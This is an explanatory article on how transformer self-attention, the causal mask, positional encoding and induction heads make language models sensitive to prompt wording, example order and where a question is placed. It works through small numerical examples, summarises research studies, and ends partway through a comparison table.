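# Why language models react to wording, order and context: self-attention and what users make of it

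## How a transformer reads a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build replies by repeating this step. Nearly all language models are based on a 2017 design, the transformer. Its central operation, self-attention, adjusts the numbers that represent each word according to the words around it. This lets a model treat "bank" differently in a message about fishing than in one about mortgages. It is also part of the reason an answer may change when someone reorders the prompt (the text a user sends), rewords it, or adds an irrelevant paragraph.

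Self-attention only partly explains why language models react to wording, order and context. Training, the way software splits words, and random choice also affect an answer, and telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how self-attention works. The mathematics is fairly simple, since the main operation is a weighted average.

### Where the design came from

Attention began in machine translation. Around 2014 a neural translation system had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turned that list into a sentence in the other language. The list had the same length however long the sentence was, so long sentences lost detail. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, addressed this by letting the decoder go back to the source sentence for each word it produced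 and give more weight to the parts that mattered for that word. The underlying network was still recurrent, meaning it processed the text one word at a time and carried a summary forward.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which keeps the attention used in earlier models but drops their recurrence. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. A recurrent network needs a separate step for every word between two related words, whereas self-attention relates any two words in a single step. Self-attention also handles all positions at once, which suits modern chips. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the inventors, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in the blog post *Transformer*. A recurrent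 network has to read word by word from "bank" to "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant, while the transformer compares the two words directly.

The first transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Most chat models today keep only the decoder, which produces text from left to right, and this matters a good deal for Uszkoreit's sentence.

### Tokens and vectors

Software first cuts a prompt such as "the river bank" into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. Common words like these are usually one token each, while a rare surname may be split into several. Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. In Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of published designs, models released in 2026 have lists of roughly 65,000 to 262,000 tokens.

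The model receives each token as its number in the model's vocabulary, not as letters. It uses that number to look up a vector, which is a row of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per vector, and IBM's Granite 4.1 30B uses 4,096. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in every prompt, so the model needs the other tokens to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

These starting vectors are part of the model's parameters, and so are the tables of numbers that later steps multiply them by. Training sets the parameters, and a user's prompt does not change them.

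The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original transformer decoder and 64 in Granite 4.1 30B. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately.

### Self-attention, worked by hand

Inside a layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of parameters to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents information that would be useful to the token if it appeared in the text. The key represents the kind of information a token has, and the value holds the information that is passed along when a query and a key match. Training sets the parameters to whatever numbers improve the prediction of the next token, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to anything a person would put into words.

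Vaswani and colleagues give the whole operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token. $QK^{T}$ is the table of matches between every query and every key, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

The line can be worked through with small invented numbers. Suppose each key has four entries, the query of "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 1, −1) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "river" and (1, 1, 1, −1) for "bank" itself. Matching the query with each key means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, which gives 0, 4 and 2. Dividing these by √4, or 2, gives scores of 0, 2 and 1.

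Softmax turns these scores into shares called attention weights, which always add up to 1. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, here 11.11. In each value, the first number stands for water and the second for money.

| Token | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
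| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The update for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values. The water entry is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 = 1.58, and the money entry is 0.24. If "savings" replaces "river", with the same score of 2 and a value of (0, 2), the update becomes 0.24 for water and 1.58 for money. The word "bank" and the parameters that act on it haven't changed, but its vector now shifts more toward money than water. The entries of real vectors don't have such clear labels, and a feature like "water" may be spread over hundreds of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

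Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. Without it, the scores here would be 0, 4 and 2, and the share of "river" would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. With keys of 64 entries, as in the original transformer, undivided scores could easily give one token almost the whole share. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would stall training, because small adjustments to the parameters would then barely change the output.

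### What surrounds the attention step

The update does not replace the old vector of "bank". A residual connection carries that vector forward unchanged, and the layer adds the update to it. If the old vector was (1, 1), the sum is (2.58, 1.24) after "river" and (1.24, 2.58) after "savings". What climbs through the stack is therefore a running total, in which the original word remains present beneath everything that the context has added. (The original transformer also rescales the total after each addition, to keep the numbers in a steady range.)

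One weighted average is a blunt tool. A token may need its grammatical subject for one purpose and a date three sentences back for another, and averaging the two together would blur both. So each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own tables for queries, keys and values. The original had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 entries each. The model joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more table to get back to 512 entries. Uszkoreit's post shows a head at work on a pair of sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and to a street in the other. In the encoder, between the fifth and sixth layers, one of the eight heads gave most of its weight to the right noun each time. (Whether such weights explain what a model does is a contested matter.)

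After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately. In the original transformer, it expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero and reduces the result back to 512. It uses the same parameters for "the", "river" and "bank" and passes no information between them. In the standard design, self-attention is therefore the only way one token can influence another, so a stray sentence can affect an answer only through self-attention.

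### The causal mask

Developers train these models to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. If "river" could draw on "bank" during training, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The causal mask prevents this by setting every score that points to a later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, the later token gets a weight of exactly zero. In "the river bank", the token "the" can draw only on itself, with a weight of 1. "River" divides its weight between "the" and itself, and "bank" divides its weight among all three tokens.

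The mask still applies when the trained model answers a user. In Uszkoreit's example, the encoder had no mask, so "bank" could draw on "river" four words later. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" are the same in every layer as they would be if the sentence ended in "road". The model can still produce a sensible continuation because "river" and every token after it can draw on "bank" and combine the two at their own positions, without changing the earlier vectors.

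Because later text never alters the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software can store and reuse them instead of recomputing them for each new token.

### Where word order comes from

Nothing in the formula refers to position. A model with neither a causal mask nor any other signal of order would therefore compute the same vector for "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In both sentences it compares the query for "bites" with the same three keys, gets the same three scores and adds up the same three weighted values, and the order of terms does not change a sum. The vectors for "dog" and "man" also match across the two sentences, so each later layer starts from identical inputs and cannot introduce a difference. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states the general result as a theorem. Shuffling the input of such a model shuffles its output vectors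 in the same way and changes nothing else, so the model cannot do any task in which order matters.

Vaswani and colleagues solved the problem with a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on where a token stands and that the model adds to the token's own vector at the start. Its entries are sines and cosines of the position number, at many different frequencies:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

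The first two entries of the position vector are 0.84 and 0.54 for position 1, and 0.14 and −0.99 for position 3. "Dog" therefore enters the model's layers as a different vector when it is the first word than when it is the third. The fast-changing entries distinguish neighbouring positions, while the slowest take more than 60,000 positions to complete a cycle. Learned position vectors performed almost identically, so the sines are convenient but not essential.

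Many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

The causal mask also provides some information about word order, even without a positional encoding. The token "dog" can draw only on itself in "dog bites man", but on all three words in "man bites dog". Sometimes order has an effect only after the first layer. In "dog man bites" and "man dog bites", the first layer gives "bites" the same mixture. The mixture differs from the second layer on, because by then "dog" and "man" have drawn on different words. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) tested models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Those trained without an encoding predicted text only slightly worse than those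 with one, and the researchers could estimate each token's position from the internal vectors. Models without a causal mask, trained to fill in blanks, did not show this effect. The researchers conjectured that the mask explains the difference. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) supports this by arguing that masked attention, unlike unmasked attention, does not treat all orderings alike.

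Omitting positional encoding looked like a curiosity in 2022 but is now routine. Raschka's gallery lists several large 2026 models, including Meta's, that apply RoPE only in layers that attend to nearby text and use no positional encoding in layers that span the whole text.

### From the last vector to a reply

After the final layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by a table with one column per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "the river bank", a model might give "was" a probability of 0.1 and "erosion" 0.01, but after "the savings bank" the probability of "erosion" would drop to almost zero.

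The software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. If it picks "was", the input becomes "the river bank was", and the computation runs again for the next position. The loop ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The words a model generates become part of its context, which is all the text it can use at a given moment, including any hidden instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. A poor word picked by chance early on therefore feeds into every later step in the same way as the user's words.

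### Every visible token can affect the result

A softmax share is always greater than zero, because *e* raised to any finite power is greater than zero, though a computer may round a small enough share down to zero. If we add a fourth earlier token to the river example with a score of −5, it still receives about 0.0006 of the weight of "bank". *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies an alternative called entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to every token whose score falls far enough below the best. Standard softmax has no such cut-off, so a paragraph about the weather in a prompt about taxes takes some share of the weight in every head that can reach it.

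Those small shares add up to a different internal state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" has its mathematical sense here, meaning that exceptions exist but a model whose training starts from random parameters has zero probability of landing on one. The researchers also ran 100,000 prompts through several models and found no match in about 5 billion pairwise comparisons of the last vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair in the final layer was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting two vectors as the same was 0.000001. In a harsher test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without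 finding a match. Their algorithm also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

The theorem establishes that an extra comma changes the vector, but this doesn't necessarily change the answer, since two slightly different vectors may both rank the same token first by a wide margin. How often the difference is large enough to change a reply has to be measured, and it varies from case to case.

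A longer prompt makes it harder for any one token to get a large share of the attention weight. If one useful token has a score of 2 and all the others have 0, the useful one gets a share of 0.45 among 10 tokens, 0.07 among 100 and 0.007 among 1,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every share must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. To keep half the weight, the useful token needs a lead over the other scores that grows with the logarithm of the length, from about 2.2 among 10 tokens to 6.9 among 1,000 and 13.8 among a million. Training can produce large leads, so this doesn't prove that long prompts must fail, but irrelevant text always takes some weight away from the useful token.

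### Earlier tokens contain nothing of later ones

Because of the mask, when a prompt gives a long document and then a question, the model computes the document's vectors without using the question. The question's tokens can still draw on the document. A person who hears the question last can reread the document with it in mind, but the model does not update the document's vectors after reading the question.

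Influence therefore runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, and it accumulates across layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) treats a stack of masked layers as a network of paths. Over two layers of "the river bank", information from "the" can reach the last position by three routes: through the first position, through "river", or through "bank". Information from "river" has two routes, and information from "bank" has only one. The paper shows that as layers are added, the mask alone shifts the mixture towards the start of the text, whatever the words there mean.

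A simple way to get round the mask is to send the prompt twice. Tokens in the second copy can draw on all of the first, so the model can read each part of the prompt in light of every other part. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this in early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models answered directly, repetition produced a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and a significant loss in none. The most striking gain was on a task that required naming the 25th person on a list of 50, with the question after the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% correct to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so length alone does not explain the gains.

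When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, most of the benefit vanished (5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties). They expected this, because written-out reasoning often starts by restating the question, which already repeats it. These models are now old, and the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones, but the asymmetry remains. *PARTREP* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and repeats only the tokens that are hard to predict from their surroundings. This kept most of the benefit while storing only 59.4% of the keys and values that full repetition requires.

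### What current models actually use

So far, this section has described full attention, in which each token can draw on every earlier one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 query–key comparisons in each head of each layer, and a prompt of a million tokens requires about 500 billion. Context windows (the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once) are now often around a million tokens, so developers have strong reasons to reduce the computation that attention requires.

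They do so in a few ways. Sliding-window attention lets a token draw only on its recent neighbours; *HySparse* (2026) mentions windows as small as 128 tokens, and names GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 among the models that alternate such layers with full ones. Sparse attention uses a quick preliminary scoring to select some earlier tokens, often 2,048 of them, and ignores the rest. Recurrent layers, which go by names such as linear attention and Mamba, return to the older idea of folding everything so far into a summary of fixed size. A hybrid combines different kinds of layer in one model. Raschka's gallery shows how far the mixtures now vary:

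| Model, 2026 | Layers that pass information between tokens |
|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B (April) | 64 full |
| Gemma 4 12B (June) | 40 sliding-window, 8 full |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 48 recurrent, 16 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 69 recurrent, 24 sparse |
| Tencent Hy4 770B (November) | 78 sparse |

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures the trend across 58 model releases with a documented attention design. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to late September. The authors chose the releases by hand and could not include models whose makers keep the attention design secret, so these counts are weak evidence of what the most popular closed chatbots do. The survey also compares eleven of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Only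 one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention in every layer. Five more combine some full-attention layers with layers that need fewer computing resources. All eleven can still retrieve individual earlier tokens, which suggests that nobody has yet found a summary good enough to replace this ability.

How closely recent models match the textbook transformer depends partly on which features one emphasizes. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka is struck by how closely they still resemble GPT-2. That is fair for the overall frame of tokens, stacked layers, residual connections and a next-token loop, but less so for attention itself. Raschka notes elsewhere that only 6 of the 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano are attention layers, and that recurrent layers carry most of the information along the text.

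Information still flows only one way in all these designs, since sliding windows, selections and running summaries also draw only on what came before. But the claim that every visible token can affect the result needs qualifying. When a sparse layer selects 2,048 tokens out of a million, the others get a weight of exactly zero in that layer. They can still affect the result through a recurrent summary, through an intermediate token that did draw on them, or by competing for a place in the selection. However, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes that every component responds smoothly to small changes, and a hard cut-off at 2,048 does not. In the newest sparse models, a stray sentence is therefore still likely to influence the answer, though softmax alone no longer guarantees it.

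## Using a word or pattern that appears only in the prompt

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a "florp" is a bill that arrives after you have moved out, and asks for a polite letter disputing two of them. The chatbot will normally use the word correctly, although its training gave "florp" no such meaning. It can also continue a pattern when someone types three lines in a made-up format and asks for a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means picking up a task, word or pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's parameters. Only attention, or a layer that replaces it in some newer models, can carry the definition from the prompt to the letter.

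### How an induction head copies

The best-understood mechanism for reusing a word or pattern from the prompt is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write this rule as A B … A → B in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

A language model given the text "Mira Tolvek arrived late. Mira" can predict that "Tolvek" comes next. The surname is invented, so the model can't have learned it in training. If each word and the full stop is one token, the model can make this prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

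In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its attention weight to the position just before the current one. At "Tolvek", it copies information about "Mira" into the vector. The residual connection keeps the original content, so the vector now represents both "Tolvek" and the fact that "Mira" came before it. Each token after the first gets the same kind of information about the token before it.

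In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the final "Mira" that matches the mark "preceded by Mira". With invented scores, the result looks like this:

| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| Tolvek | Mira | 6 | 0.988 |
| arrived | Tolvek | 0 | 0.002 |
| late | arrived | 0 | 0.002 |
| . | late | 0 | 0.002 |
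| Mira | . | 0 | 0.002 |

The head matches on the mark but passes along the token "Tolvek" itself as the value, which makes "Tolvek" more likely to be the next word.

The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Tolvek" and the second "Mira" share no information at the start. Ordinary one-layer models never showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by letting each key mix in the key of the token before it, which does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too.

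The rule applies whatever A and B are, so it works as well for an invented surname as for a common one. If the software splits a word into several tokens, the head can copy it one token at a time.

Copying from earlier text can produce wrong predictions when the text doesn't repeat itself. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book while induction heads were forming. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at completing "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had earlier come before "Dursley" and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

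Some older models fall into loops for a related reason. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. 82% of the outputs ended up repeating. These loops relied partly on different attention heads from the loops they set off by putting repeated text in the prompt, so copying from context is only one of the causes.

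### From copying a word to learning a task

Models can continue a format with new content, which literal copying can't explain. Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that match more loosely. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. The same head also copied random sequences literally.

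From such cases they suggested that induction heads, both strict and loose, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was strong for small models built only from attention, where removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads appeared in training at the same time as in-context learning improved. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which isn't the same as learning a task from examples.

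*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole, such as "give the capital of this country". To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

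Across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads seriously reduced accuracy on new tasks. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. On the older measure, which compares the 500th token with the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, so both research groups were largely right about what they had measured.

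Induction heads also remain essential when the task is close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed them from models predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance.

Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training and change later, and they speculated that learning to copy helps models go on to learn tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying, about 32% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of the same model trained normally. But on 34 tasks that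 normally call for an answer from outside the prompt (given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the answer is "Cairo"), it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normally trained model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. With such cases excluded, the model trained without copying scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

These are low scores from small models, and the training weakened induction heads without eliminating them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that task learning develops from copying. It also suggests that some apparent task learning in ordinary models is copying an answer that happens to appear in the prompt.

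### What happens with invented labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, based on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and no chat training. In a typical prompt, each line has a sentence followed by an invented label, "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The label on the last line is left blank.

About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, into the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels. This mechanism is the same as an induction head's, except that it matches a class instead of an exact token.

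The researchers checked this by swapping single sentences. Replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another of the same class changed them by about 8%, so almost nothing about the sentence except its class affected the answer.

The models gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. One reason is that heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the label-copying heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, because attention has to go somewhere even when there is nothing to retrieve, and the model often produces neither label. A second example therefore adds evidence and also switches on retrieval by repeating a label. Gao and Gao did not study definitions in plain language,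 like that of "florp", and the numbers of examples they report may not hold for chatbots.

The models could not learn some patterns, such as labeling words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples the prompt contained. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the label vectors by hand, accuracy on such patterns rose from 50% to 71%. The copying mechanism worked but had lacked the class information it needed for matching. Splitting words into tokens is a likely cause, since a model receives tokens and not letters.

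Familiar words also have meanings that can conflict with the examples in a prompt. When the examples swapped the labels "animal" and "food", the effects of the examples and of the words' ordinary meanings nearly cancelled out on average. An invented word avoids this conflict because it has no earlier meaning. Wei and colleagues (2023) had found that only large models followed such swapped labels, so this matters less for the strongest chatbots than for a small model running on a laptop.

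Even copying from context depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models and switched off either the top induction head or the network in the same layer that processes each token separately. Switching off the network hurt copying about as much as switching off the head, or more.

### The order of the examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that in their main test model, Gemma 2 2B, the vector that represents the task is close to a weighted sum of one contribution per example. On ordinary prompts, the heads that build this vector give more weight to later examples, so reordering the examples can change the sum.

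The causal mask lets each example draw only on earlier ones, so reordering the examples changes their vectors as well as their weights. Wang and colleagues found that drawing on earlier examples mostly helps. With ten examples, it shifted attention back towards the earlier ones and towards those that make the task clear. If the task is to put words in lower case, "cat → cat" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, and the model gave such examples less weight.

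Lu and colleagues (2022) found that, in the models of the time, reordering the same examples in a prompt could move accuracy from near chance to near the best results then known. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places that finding among a dozen or so studies in which answers also shifted with the prompt's format and the choice of examples.

The small models that Gao and Gao tested in 2026 are steadier, but only on average. Shuffling the examples did not change the average preference for the correct label, but on half of the individual prompts it changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. With twelve examples, Qwen3-4B gave the correct label a probability of about 66% on a typical prompt, counting only the two labels. Dividing the odds of the correct label by 2.7 would lower that probability to 42%, and the model's answer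 would then be wrong.

The steadiness comes from two tendencies that roughly cancel out. The heads that copy labels favour recent examples, while about two dozen others push against whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled the opposing heads, the average preference for the correct label nearly tripled, but the model then leaned towards the most recent label. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also reports heads that work against correct answers, so such opposition is probably common. Training produced this balance, and the attention formula doesn't guarantee it for a particular prompt.

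Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gao and Gao tested the leading chatbots, which may be less fragile than the models of 2022. But a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that order no longer matters, because a benchmark averages over many prompts and a user usually has just one.

### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the parameters

A model can also get a fact from training, and it then uses the fact much less flexibly. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked for the missing half in both directions. In a separate test, they left the model as it was and put the fact in the prompt, along with three solved examples of the task. The largest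 version of GPT-3 gave these results:

| Order of the fact | Trained on it, asked in the same order | Trained on it, asked in reverse | Fact in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

After training on facts that began with a name, the model was given the rest of a fact and asked for the name. It gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign, even a weak one, that it had learned the fact in that direction. Larger models, more wordings of the facts and more data did not help.

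Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to make B more probable after A, but never requires the model to produce A from B. In a prompt, by contrast, the name and the description both come before the question, so the question's tokens can draw on either.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A well-known example is Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training text contained, and the company may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals.

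Later work confirmed the contrast but found it smaller for some kinds of facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same fictional celebrities. The model reversed almost none of the facts correctly after training on them, but nearly all of them when the entire dataset was in the prompt. With nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt still worked better, but by a smaller margin. When the facts belonged to a larger set of connected facts about categories and their properties, training alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from related facts.

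Putting the material in the prompt barely helped when a test gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, and asked for everything that followed from it. The researchers also had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size before putting them in the prompt, partly because longer contexts made the model's answers worse.

The reversal curse results from how models are trained, and other kinds of training reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training involves filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their reversals. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models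 after this kind of training and concluded that they behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they can use either way.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps somewhat. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model trained to write out its reasoning could reverse some facts it had learned in training, while a model with ordinary training could reverse none. It still did worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. For someone using a chatbot, pasting in the relevant passage is therefore more reliable than counting on the model to recall it when asked in an unfamiliar way.

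A model that has used "florp" correctly all afternoon retains nothing of the word once the definition is gone from its context, unless the software saves it and puts it back. A correct letter about florps is therefore good evidence that the model can combine new information with what it already has, whether or not one calls that understanding, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned the word as a person would, who might still remember it next week.

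Lampinen and colleagues used learning from a prompt to improve learning from training. They put the training facts in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added this text to the training data. A model trained on the enlarged set answered the reversed celebrity questions about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt.

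## Putting the document before or after the question

When someone asks a chatbot about a document, they can put the question before or after the document. Language models mostly do better with the question last, sometimes by a wide margin, although a person would usually want it first to know what to look for. The causal mask alone doesn't determine which order is better, because whichever comes first can't draw on the other.

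In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models the same reading questions in both orders. The models were decoder-only versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from four tests. LogiQA has logic problems from the Chinese civil service examination, SciQ has science questions with a short supporting passage, and RACE-M and RACE-H have English reading exercises from Chinese middle and high schools.

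Every item had a passage, a question and four options. One prompt put the passage before the question and options, and the other put it after them. Both prompts ended with "Among A to D, the answer is:". The researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last. All 21 models did worse with the passage last, by 10 to 19 points. On RACE-M, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.6% to 62.8%.

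### Three possible explanations

Ok and Lee found little evidence that the gap arises because models have seen more prompts with the passage first. If it did, chat training should widen the gap, since passage-first prompts are common in the data used for it. But when they compared nine models with their chat-trained versions, the gap was 14.70 points before chat training and 14.12 after. They also put up to five solved examples in the prompt, all with the passage last, to get the models used to that format. This raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

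Neither test is decisive. The models may have been trained on many passage-first exercises before chat training, and five examples are very few compared with all of a model's training data. But unfamiliarity seems to be at most a small part of the explanation.

Another possibility is that the models lose track of the options while they process a long passage. Ok and Lee checked this by asking the models to repeat each option word for word. They did so 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first, so the options were still available to them.

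The remaining explanation is the causal mask. Suppose a passage states that a ferry runs daily in summer but only at weekends in winter. The question is which day in January a visitor can take it, and the options are Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. If the passage comes first, the token "Sunday" can draw on "weekends" and "winter", so its vector can already encode that this option fits. If the passage comes last, the vector for "Sunday" is computed without it, and would be the same if the ferry ran only on Mondays.

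Ok and Lee also put this formally. The mask makes the vector at position $t$ a function of the tokens up to $t$ and of nothing else:

$$h_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

If $C$ is the passage, $Q$ the question and $O$ the options, the option vectors are $f(C,Q,O)$ with the passage first and $f(Q,O)$ with the passage last. In the second case, they contain no information about the passage beyond what is already in the question and options.

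### Why the last position doesn't make up for it

The last position in the prompt can draw on both the passage and the options, but it can't send information back to the options. If the passage comes last, this position has to collect the four options, find the relevant part of the passage and compare them, all in one pass through the layers. Putting the passage first lets much of that comparison take place at the options' own positions, so the last position only has to pick out the option that fits.

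Ok and Lee call this a single-step bottleneck. The name is a slight exaggeration, because all the words of "Among A to D, the answer is:" come after the passage and can draw on both parts. But those words are only a few tokens, and none restates an option.

The mask makes the task harder, but not mathematically impossible. Ok and Lee point out that an ideal model could do all the matching at the last position, but current models don't do this well. How well a model does it depends on its training.

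### Models without the mask

If the mask is responsible, models that let earlier tokens draw on later ones should hardly care about the order. Ok and Lee tried several kinds:

| Model | Earlier tokens can draw on later ones | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only transformers | no | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba-7B (chat version) | no | 74.0% | 55.2% | 18.7 |
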